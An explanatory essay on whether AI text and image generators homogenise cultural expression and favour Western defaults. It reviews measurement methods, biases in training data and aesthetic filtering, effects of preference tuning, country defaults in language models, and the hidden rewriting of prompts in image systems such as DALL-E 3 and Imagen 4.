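# Do AI image and text generators erase cultural nuance and push non-Western users toward Western style?

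## What is being claimed, and how it can be measured

People all over the world use generative AI systems to produce text or pictures from short written requests. American companies build most of the best-known systems, and a growing body of research examines whether these systems erode cultural detail in what people write and draw. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) includes two essays by Indian participants about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. One participant wrote unaided and described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps, honouring cows, and four days of sweets and firecrackers. The other wrote with an AI that suggested phrases during typing. That essay still mentions lamps and fireworks, but much of it could describe a holiday anywhere, with "family gatherings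 and joyous celebrations", new clothes, gifts, and "happiness and warmth". The researchers chose the pair as an illustration, and because different people wrote the essays, the contrast alone doesn't show that the AI caused the difference.

The question is whether AI systems generally make work from different cultures more alike, whether they shift it toward Western (usually American) conventions, and whether their users notice the change.

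### From a request to an output

A text generator is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "My favourite food is", the probabilities depend only on what tended to follow such words in the training data and on later training that makes some kinds of answer more likely.

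In many image generators, one component converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Another starts from random specks and cleans them up over many small steps, steering toward the kind of picture that accompanied similar words in training. Some newer systems build the picture piece by piece instead, much as a language model builds a sentence. In several products, a language model first expands the request into a longer description, which may add a white dress to "a wedding" before the image is generated.

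A default is what a system produces when a request leaves something unspecified. Someone who asks for a wedding scene, for example, seldom names a country, so the system has to supply one. In the autocomplete tool that Agarwal and colleagues built, the first food suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Adding the instruction "Give American suggestions" did not change this pattern, but typing some Indian context did. Users can therefore change a default if they realise there is one.

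### Four different claims

Public discussion often combines several claims. *AI is changing more than your writing*, a university news article from USC Dornsife, uses the term "cultural homogenization" in discussing three effects that can each occur without the others: people coming to sound alike, answers that reflect American or European norms, and stereotyped accounts of non-Western traditions.

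Homogenisation means that works by different people become more similar to one another, whether or not they become more Western. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked three language models for a metaphor involving time and found that they repeatedly chose rivers. Users who accept that metaphor will write more alike, but not more Western, because Confucius and Greek writers both compared passing time to a river. Sameness is also not always a fault. Jain and colleagues point out that everyone who asks for the answer to a sum should get the same one, but people who ask for a story should get different ones.

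Westernisation is change toward the content or style typical of Western work. Suppose ten Indian writers set out to describe ten different Indian festivals, and an AI leads one to write about Thanksgiving instead, another about Oktoberfest, a third about Bastille Day, and so on. The ten essays would be as varied as before, but they would all be about Western festivals.

Flattening reduces a culture to a few details that appear whatever the subject. An illustrator might ask for a wedding, an office and a classroom in Chennai and get marigold garlands in all three. The generator has added nothing Western and left out nothing requested, and with only one illustrator, there is no convergence between people. If the repeated detail is a familiar cliché, the flattening is also stereotyping. Exoticisation means describing a culture as strange or picturesque, as an outsider would. In the writing experiment,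 an Indian participant working without AI described biryani by its Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while another, using AI, praised "rich flavors and spices".

Cultural erasure is the loss of a culture's specific details, either because they disappear or because a simpler version replaces them. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) looked for both in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, using 280 travel recommendations that a language model gave in response to prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" No city in West, Central or East Africa appeared. South Asia appeared in about 9% of answers, mainly when the user was interested in spirituality, so the region was both missing from most answers and mostly reduced to one theme. London was the only Northern European city recommended, which left out Stockholm and Dublin as completely as Lagos, so erasure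 also happens within the West.

Saying that something has been erased implies a comparison with a version in which it is present. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to spell out that comparison. Their definition has six parts: the thing erased, the output being examined, the knowledge the output ought to reflect, a better alternative, how the output plays the thing down by comparison, and the historical pattern that makes this objectionable. For the Diwali essay, the thing erased might be the worship of Lakshmi, and the knowledge is whatever the writer knows about the festival. The alternative is the essay the same person would have written alone. Nobody has seen that essay, so researchers have to estimate it from other people's essays, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

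### Similarity of embeddings

The commonest measurement starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image. A neural network called an encoder produces the list, and its training aims to give related items similar numbers. Cosine similarity then scores how closely two embeddings, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so that only direction affects the score. If a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, each length is 5, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Scores run from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. To test for homogenisation, researchers average the score over all pairs of texts in a group, then compare the averages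 for groups that wrote with and without AI.

A rise in average similarity is large or small relative to how much the scores vary. The usual measure of this effect size, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If average similarity rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.10, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Effect sizes deserve more attention here than significance tests, because 24 writers make 276 pairs, and a test that treats every pair as independent can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

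The meaning of a raw cosine score depends on the encoder, the length of the texts and their topics. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that two random Reddit comments score 0.92 on average with one encoder, 0.52 with a second and 0.11 with a third. With the first encoder, the same comments scored 0.904 when cut to ten words and 0.968 when cut to 150. That difference is eight times as large as the "homogenisation" that Liu had reported from the same forums in an earlier study. Shared topics also raise scores. Comments became more similar in weeks of big political news, then less similar again. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a general-purpose encoder seemed good at matching posts by the same student, probably because each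 student tended to post within one course.

These faults do the most harm in studies that follow a website over several years. Liu and Shu examined 31 studies and judged six of the twelve that compare periods to be at risk, compared with four of the nineteen that compare groups at one time. Random assignment gives a good deal of protection against these faults. When Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment on short stories, the finding that AI ideas made stories more alike held with all three encoders. A common statistical correction reversed the finding, but they think the correction was at fault.

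Results can also depend on which features of a text are measured. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared entries to programming contests and found that the literal code had grown more alike since 2019, while embeddings meant to capture the programmer's approach showed no convergence. Embeddings of literary prose probably reflect both wording and approach, since *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports signs that they keep traces of an author's style even after a language model has rewritten the text. Embeddings are still a fairly good rough guide to what readers perceive. Across 105 pairs of AI responses, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between embedding scores and people's judgments of difference, compared with about 0.65 for a measure based on shared vocabulary.

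Cosine similarity is also symmetric, meaning that the score of a with b equals the score of b with a. It can show that Indian and American essays have become more similar, but on its own it cannot show whether the Indian essays, the American essays, or both changed.

### Guessing the author's country

A second method trains a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to predict an author's country from an essay, and then tests it on new essays. If it is less accurate when people write with AI, the AI has weakened the features of their writing that indicated their country.

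However, the classifier may be relying on obvious clues, such as a mention of Diwali, rather than on style. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, therefore masked names, places and nationalities before asking a language model to guess the native language of people writing in English. With nine languages to choose from, it was right 88.9% of the time on the original essays and 28.7% after an AI had paraphrased them. When they could not identify the language, one model tended to answer Spanish and another Chinese, so these wrong answers are not evidence that the paraphrases had become more Spanish or more Chinese. Similarly, a classifier that starts to label Indian essays "American" may only be giving its default answer.

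Falling accuracy can also mean that writers are all converging on a new style. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, compared research paper abstracts from three periods. European authors who once used "the" and "a" frequently came to use them less, approaching the level once typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano interpret this as a drift toward the register of language models rather than native English.

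### Judgments by people from the culture

Only someone who knows the culture can tell that a ritual is depicted wrongly, that a garment belongs to another region, or that a description sounds like a tourist's. No encoder has been shown to make these judgments reliably, so the strongest studies ask people who know the culture to judge the output.

Human raters do not always agree, however. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, annotators agreed 90% of the time overall on whether two responses differed in a meaningful way, but only 74% of the time on creative writing, which matters most here. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reports a related concern from the research it surveys, that a rater's personal taste may be mistaken for the view of a whole culture. Readers who judge one text at a time also cannot detect homogenisation, because a river metaphor that seems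 fine in one text becomes a problem only when it recurs across hundreds of them.

### A line of styles

With all three methods, a shift toward the AI model's own style can be mistaken for a shift toward American style. Suppose writing styles lie on a line, with unassisted Indian writing at 0, unassisted American writing at 10 and the AI model at 8. If AI moves each group halfway to the model, Indian writing lands at 4 and American writing at 9, and the gap between them falls from 10 to 5.

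Indian writing with AI is at a distance of 6 from unassisted American writing, while American writing with AI is still at a distance of 9 from unassisted Indian writing. Both groups moved toward the AI's style, but the result looks like Westernisation because that style was already closer to American writing.

The position of the model can be varied while the halfway rule stays the same:

| Model's position | Indian writing with AI | American writing with AI | Gap between them | Indian with AI to unassisted American | American with AI to unassisted Indian |
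|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The gap is 5 in every row because it depends only on how strongly the AI pulls, so a narrowing gap doesn't show the direction of the change. The last two columns do, and a study needs them or something equivalent to support a claim of Westernisation. The distinction may not matter to the Indian writer in the first row, though, since the essay has become more American whatever the mechanism.

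Real writers behave in roughly this way. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own languages, first unaided and then with two AI drafts, one direct and one indirect and apologetic. Americans shifted toward a Japanese style as readily as Japanese employees shifted toward an American one, measured by markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.7 and changed the American count by only 0.5, while the indirect draft raised the American count by 4.9 and changed the Japanese count by 0.2.

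Much of this is close to mechanical, because on average more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts for their contrast, so the experiment shows how much a draft far from the writer's own style can change an email, but not how direct ordinary models' drafts are. Directness also depends on the language of the prompt, since the three models they tried wrote far more indirect drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English.

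### "Western" and "non-Western"

The question divides people into two groups, Western and non-Western, and so do many of the studies. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the United States does not stand for every Western culture, nor India for every non-Western one, and that both contain many cultures. Individual items can also be mislabelled. They count sushi, which is Japanese, among the suggestions with a Western bias. A mention of Christmas in an Indian essay may reflect the writer's own culture, since India has tens of millions of Christians, and three of the 24 Indian participants who wrote without AI chose it as their favourite festival.

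Such shortcuts are normal in the field. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 90 papers and found that 37 used region as a stand-in for culture and 35 used language. Of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 36% used nationality, and many described their own stand-in as too narrow or too coarse. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) cites a test that groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. In *CultureMINE*, a survey of more than 375 papers, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) warn that these categories can make a culture look fixed and uniform, which is close to the flattening that researchers are trying to detect.

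Researchers keep using country labels as stand-ins for culture mostly for practical reasons. Recruitment sites record a participant's country, whereas ethnicity, as Qadri and colleagues note, is recorded differently from place to place or not at all. Country labels also make it possible to replicate a study, and they can reveal a large imbalance between, say, American and Indian content. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats such stand-ins as a partial view of a culture, which seems about right.

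Researchers at USC Dornsife propose a narrower term than "Western". They use "WHELM", for Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male, because they argue that the models reflect a particular part of Western society. If so, a farmer in rural Alabama may also be some distance from the models' default, and a study that compares only countries would not detect the difference.

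## Where the defaults come from: training data, beauty scores and tuning

A model's defaults depend on which data its makers collected, what they filtered out and which outputs they rewarded during tuning. A cultural preference can enter at any of these steps without anyone intending it.

### What the makers collected

Much of the text and many of the captioned pictures in training sets come from Common Crawl, a US non-profit's archive of public websites. English makes up about 45% of a 2025 snapshot, according to figures in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026). German, with 134 million speakers, makes up 6%, and Hindi, with 609 million, makes up 0.19%, so the archive holds about 140 times as much German per speaker as Hindi. Hausa, with 94 million speakers, makes up 0.0027%. These shares are only a rough guide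 to cultural coverage, since many Indians and Nigerians write online in English.

The language of a dataset's captions strongly affects which countries its pictures come from. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) estimated the pictures' countries of origin from captions that mention common things such as dresses and flags. In every English-captioned dataset, the United States, Britain and Canada were overrepresented, and African and South American countries were underrepresented. Among Japanese captions, Japan came first. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found a similar imbalance by counting country names in the captions of one large English-language dataset. The United States ranked third overall, with 1.67 million captions, but first among pictures with people in them. Such counts may understate the number of American pictures, because someone captioning a photo in Ohio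 has little reason to add "USA".

### How an aesthetic score selects pictures

Pictures scraped from the web include many adverts, logos and blurry snapshots, so developers filter them. One influential filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, made it for LAION, a non-profit he founded to create open datasets. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) tests what the predictor favours and reconstructs its history from public documents and an unlisted video.

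People first rate pictures from 1 to 10. An encoder called CLIP converts each picture into an embedding, and a small neural network learns to predict the average rating from it. The network can then score billions of unrated pictures, and developers keep those above a chosen cut-off. Of LAION's 5.86 billion captioned pictures, about 1.2 billion had English captions and scored at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on these. About 625,000 of them, or roughly one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use this smaller set for fine-tuning.

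The ratings came from three sources. About 60% of the rated pictures were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language contest site, where each received around 210 votes. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active raters supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which were meant to teach the predictor about pictures containing text. The typical picture in these last two sets had a single rating.

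Nobody surveyed the raters' nationalities, so the claims that most were Western are inferences, though reasonable ones. The creator of the second set assumed that most lived in the United States and Europe, and warned that their taste would lean toward fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. Taylor and colleagues infer a Western majority on the contest site from its language and from who was online between 2002 and 2012.

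Contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes, while the other raters judged how much they liked a picture. Averaging the votes hid disagreement, because a picture that half the voters love and half dislike gets a middling score. The researchers who collected the contest data had found that the photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann gave the three sets of ratings equal weight because the result suited his "subjective taste", and he invited others to improve on the model.

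### What scored high and what scored low

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. The two artists with the most works among them were Japanese printmakers known for landscapes, Hokusai with 32 and Hiroshige with 23. Results for eight of the museum's 19 departments show how uneven the scores were:

| Department | Images | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
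|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 548 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 474 | 49 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 15 | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 12 | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 7 | 0 |

About 21% of the European paintings scored 6 or more, while nothing from Africa, the ancient Americas or Oceania did. Part of this gap comes from the medium, because the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures of landscapes and people than to photographs of objects. European sculpture and decorative art scored lower than Islamic art, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score in the museum. Comparing paintings only with paintings would show how much cultural preference remains, which department totals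 can't show. The 177 works that scored at least 6.5 include 60 Japanese woodblock prints. These account for all 60 works from the Asian Art department in that group, so probably no Chinese or Indian work reached 6.5. Even if a carved mask scores low because it is an object, filtering by score still removes it from the training data.

A second test used 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia. Most are by Western artists of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s, so the works differ mainly in style. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city scenes. One of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, but none of Dalí's 479, Warhol's 107 or the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Taylor and colleagues think the score is better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

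Taylor and colleagues also searched the captions in LAION's own filtered collection. Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to reach a beauty score of 6.5, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians did better than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. Captions mentioning Asian or African people did better than those mentioning Europeans, which doesn't fit a simple preference for the West. However, they point out that people seldom write in a caption that someone is white.

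It is hard to say how much this filter affects current image generators, partly because companies now disclose little about their training data. Stability AI, for example, described the data for a 2024 model only as synthetic and "filtered publicly available data". The audit also did not measure the effect on new pictures, because it scored existing ones and did not train a generator with and without the filter. Developers also use the predictor to evaluate finished generators, which favors the same kinds of pictures again.

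### Which country a language model chooses

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which cultures language models default to. They wrote 1,320 questions that don't name a place, such as "What values shape family life?", and told the models to choose a place. They translated the questions into 24 languages, making 31,680 in all, and gave them to eight models. Another model then listed the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample the researchers checked by hand.

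On average, about two-thirds of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. The share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It was highest for languages with little text online, reaching 83% for Assamese, although an answer about anywhere in India, such as Delhi, would count as local for Assamese. Each model's answers referred to an average of 157 countries when the questions were in English and 38 when they were in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, those with a larger share of Common Crawl tended to get answers that covered more countries (a rank correlation of 0.84).

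When the models didn't give a local answer, five of the eight named Japan most often. A sixth, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, named Japan and the United States equally often, and the other two named the United States most often. Even in English, where the United States counts as a local answer, Japan came up 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. But Japan led in only 12 of the 23 languages other than Japanese, including Spanish, French and Chinese, while the United States led in the other 11, including Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Korean. By topic, the United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history.

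Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found the more familiar bias toward American answers. In *Location Not Found*, they asked 32 models, in 12 languages, factual questions whose answers differ by country, such as the emergency phone number. In languages other than English, the American answer was correct for 26% of the combinations of question and country, but it appeared in 50% of the models' answers. The excess was largest for questions about language, government and infrastructure, at 23 to 30 percentage points, and was only 7 points for leisure and culture. This difference between topics may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, because most of the Basque and Cardiff questions are about culture.

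Models more often added the American answer to the local one than replaced it. In 17.5% of responses, a model gave both a correct local answer and the American one, for instance listing +82 and +1 when asked in Korean for a phone code. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model gave a French-speaking user 17 September 1787 as the date of the constitution.

### Before and after tuning

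Some developers publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches it to follow requests. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight such pairs on the English questions. The table gives the number of answers that mention each country, before and after tuning:

| Model | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
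| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 85 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 116 → 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 80 → 18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 71 → 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 73 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 32 → 310 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 35 → 140 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 67 → 192 |

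They conclude that tuning strengthens the preference for both Japan and the United States. Their counts support this for Japan, whose mentions rose in all eight models, but mentions of the United States rose in four and fell in four. The counts also overstate the increases, because base models failed to give a usable answer to an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 after tuning. As a share of usable answers, Japan rose from about 14% to 26%, and the United States fell from about 28% to 26%. Average mentions of India fell from 146 to 92, Mexico from 34 to 14 and Russia from 26 to 3. Tuned models named more countries in total but spread their answers less evenly among them.

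Base and tuned models are hard to compare because base models drift off topic, and the off-topic text can be mistaken for variety. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, therefore compare only the relevant key terms in each answer. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues had to give their base models sample questions and answers first. When they gave three tuned models the same samples, the bias toward Japan and the United States largely remained.

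On factual questions, Mor-Lan and colleagues found that tuning increased the excess of American answers in every model family they compared. Tuned models list more possible answers, and the models whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in American answers (a correlation of 0.95). The measure counts any response that includes the American answer, so longer lists raise it unless they leave America out. Longer lists also made coverage fairer among countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Honduras.

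The developer of the Olmo models publishes a copy after each stage of tuning, so it is possible to see when the change happens. Most of the increase came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Olmo 2 7B's mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 in this stage and reached 566 by the end of tuning. Olmo 3 7B's mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 and then to 478, although its base version had failed on almost half the questions.

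Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the variety of meaning in Olmo 3's answers across 15 tasks. One version lost 62% of its variety when trained to imitate reasoning written by just two other models, then another 4% when trained on preferred answers. A version that went on to learn from a wider range of sources was down 38% after imitation and lost another 23% in preference training. The two versions kept similar shares of the original variety, 34% and 38%. Some of the loss is desirable, since removing wrong answers also reduces variety. But stories have no wrong answers to remove, and the variety in 16 attempts at one story prompt still fell from the equivalent of about seven distinct stories to fewer than three. An AI judge preferred the tuned stories more than 97% of the time.

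Models differ in which training stage narrows their output most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model to imitate examples preserved variety and preference training removed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can even leave a model's output more varied than the writing it imitates, depending on the model and the examples.

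### How a small majority becomes a near-certain answer

The mathematics of preference training narrows the range of a model's outputs. Suppose a model asked to describe a wedding mentions a white dress half the time and a red sari the other half. When raters compare the two descriptions, 60% prefer the white dress.

Developers first turn these choices into a reward score for each answer, set so that a larger gap between two scores means a larger majority. They then train the model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out the model that best satisfies this objective. If a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers, their result amounts to:

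new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent is 10. The old odds are 1 and the raters' odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the new odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The model now describes a white dress 98% of the time. If 80% of raters had preferred it, the figure would be 99.9999%. The starting point makes little difference, since a model that began with only 30% white dresses would still reach 96%.

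This happens because the model gets a slightly higher reward each time it chooses the white dress, and no part of the reward depends on matching the 60/40 split among raters. Only the penalty counteracts this, and it is weak. If the penalty's weight, β, were 1, the model would settle at 60/40. Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that rewards variety separately.

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, and real training may not reach that point. Favoring the majority also helps when the minority votes are mistakes. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably noise.

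The formula doesn't specifically favour Western style. If 60% of raters had preferred the sari, the model would describe saris 98% of the time. Preference training by itself therefore makes outputs more alike, and which style they move towards depends on the raters and on what the model had learned before. Raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar, which *Verbalized Sampling* calls typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarises evidence that raters show this bias even when choosing between equally correct answers, and that collecting more ratings doesn't remove it. What feels familiar presumably depends on where a rater grew up.

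Preference training also cannot add what a model never learned, such as a wedding custom missing from its training data. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that an answer with zero probability before this training still has zero probability after it, however much raters would have liked it.

Most of the preference for Japan appeared in the Olmo models while they were learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training, so the formula probably doesn't explain it. The example answers are a likelier source, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues recommend examining them.

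### Models built outside the West

Chinese models answered the open questions much like American ones, which suggests that American developers are not the main cause of a Western default. Excluding answers about countries associated with the question's language, Alibaba's Qwen3 named Japan 1,861 times, the United States 483 times and China 434 times. DeepSeek's model ranked the three countries in the same order by number of mentions. The older Qwen2.5 models do show some trace of their origin, since tuning sharply increased their mentions of China.

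Models lean more clearly toward the United States in surveys of values. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a questionnaire used to compare national cultures. When the prompt named no culture, most of the models' answers were closest to those of Americans. The models had trouble matching Chinese answers even when asked to, although two of the eight came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also found DeepSeek's models closer to American values than to Chinese ones. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), five models with downloadable weights fell close together in a Western-leaning part of a world map of values. However, Falcon 3, from Abu Dhabi, showed almost no excess of American answers in the test by Mor-Lan and colleagues. The American model Grok 4 showed the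 largest excess, at 42 percentage points.

A developer's nationality may predict so little partly because models are trained on one another's output. Olmo 3 is American, but it was trained to imitate the reasoning of two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a later set of examples came from OpenAI's models. Olmo 3 began to favour Japan during this imitation training, and the newer Qwen and DeepSeek models favour Japan too. The preference may have come from the models it imitated, though nobody has tested this.

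"Western default" therefore describes English-captioned picture collections, answers to values surveys and many factual answers fairly well. It is less accurate for the cultural examples that language models choose, which come first from cultures associated with the question's language and often next from Japan. The attention to Japan may itself be partly Western. Taylor and colleagues connect the high scores of Japanese prints to Western artists' long-standing fascination with Asian art, and a language model that keeps mentioning Japan may be repeating what foreigners like to write about it. Counting country names cannot show whether it is, but Japanese readers could judge whether the answers describe the country as they know it or as a guidebook would.

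## How image systems rewrite a request before drawing it

A language model that expands a request for an image generator can add its own cultural defaults to the picture. When researchers asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", a language model turned the request into a description of a politician in a dark suit, with the Sydney Opera House behind and a koala in a eucalyptus tree in front. DALL-E 3 then drew from that description. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial systems to find out how much cultural stereotyping enters at this rewriting step.

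### From a short request to a long one

In prompt revision, the product adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to the user's request and sends both to a language model. The model writes a longer description, and the image generator draws from it. In an example from *Prompt transformation*, Microsoft's guide for customers who used DALL-E 3 through its service, the request was for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline, and the model added a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and the snowy peak of Mount Rainier.

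Companies have practical reasons for rewriting requests. In a forum thread titled *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee explained that DALL-E 3 had learned from very detailed descriptions, even of simple pictures, and so works best with detailed requests. Microsoft says it also aims to make the pictures more diverse and to reduce requests for things like public figures, copyrighted characters and violence.

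A two-word request leaves the language model to invent nearly every detail. Google's Imagen 4 expanded "a couple" into a man in a blue linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress embracing on a beach at sunset. For "a family", the DALL-E 3 system described a picnic in a park with an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. That mixture presumably comes from the instruction to make pictures diverse. If so, a company can change what its system draws by default by rewording the language model's instructions, without retraining the image generator.

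A system prompt can affect an image even when the system doesn't rewrite the request as text. In some newer generators, a language model follows a built-in system prompt while converting the request directly into an embedding. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested four generators of this kind and four without a language model, using 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations. The four with a language model drew less even mixtures of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The two groups also differ in other ways, so a second test is more informative. When Park and colleagues removed the system prompt, the embeddings of neutral requests such as "A botanist" became less strongly associated with one gender, and gendered terms were much rarer when the embeddings were converted back into words. The study covers demographics rather than national culture, but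 it shows that assumptions can enter before the generator draws anything.

### What users can see and switch off

Urman and colleagues report that people using the companies' websites typically see the picture but not the rewritten prompt, and can't turn rewriting off. This is one reason users may not realise that the system added a detail. Developers who connect their own software to the models have more control, but how much depends on the product.

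Microsoft gave developers DALL-E 3's rewritten prompt along with the picture but did not let them disable or customise the rewriting. The OpenAI employee on the forum suggested asking the model, partly in capital letters, to add no detail and use the prompt as it was. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that Imagen 4 rewrites prompts by default and returns the new text only if the original prompt was under 30 words. Developers can turn rewriting off, but Google warns that picture quality may suffer. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation explains that a chat model automatically revises prompts for its GPT Image models, and that developers can read the revised prompt or call the image model directly instead of going through a chat model. Urman and colleagues had planned to audit xAI's system too, but around March 2026 the company stopped returning the rewritten text.

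Hidden rewriting can work against people who know exactly what they want. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people try at least ten times to copy a target picture. One group used the older DALL-E 2, another used DALL-E 3 with most of the rewriting suppressed, and a third used DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting. Nobody told the participants that a model might change their words. DALL-E 3 made closer copies than DALL-E 2, but normal rewriting erased 58% of the improvement. The targets were business, design and architectural pictures, so the experiment did not test cultural detail. Unrequested additions also probably do the most damage in copying tasks. But an illustrator with a particular courtyard or garment in mind has a similar task.

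### The WORLDVIEW audit

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room". They wrote 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, holidays, politics, policing and fashion. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds worked on the prompts to keep Western assumptions out of the wording. The researchers used each prompt once as a baseline, in English with no place named. They then added a place and translated the prompt into a language spoken there, so the systems received "a living room in Italy" in Italian.

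The WORLDVIEW prompt collection covers 15 languages and 31 pairings of language and place. Switzerland, for example, appears three times, in German, French and Italian. The collection has 280 baseline prompts and another 280 for each pairing, for a total of 8,960. The researchers sent every prompt to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. For GPT-Image-1.5, they chose a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to rewrite the prompts.

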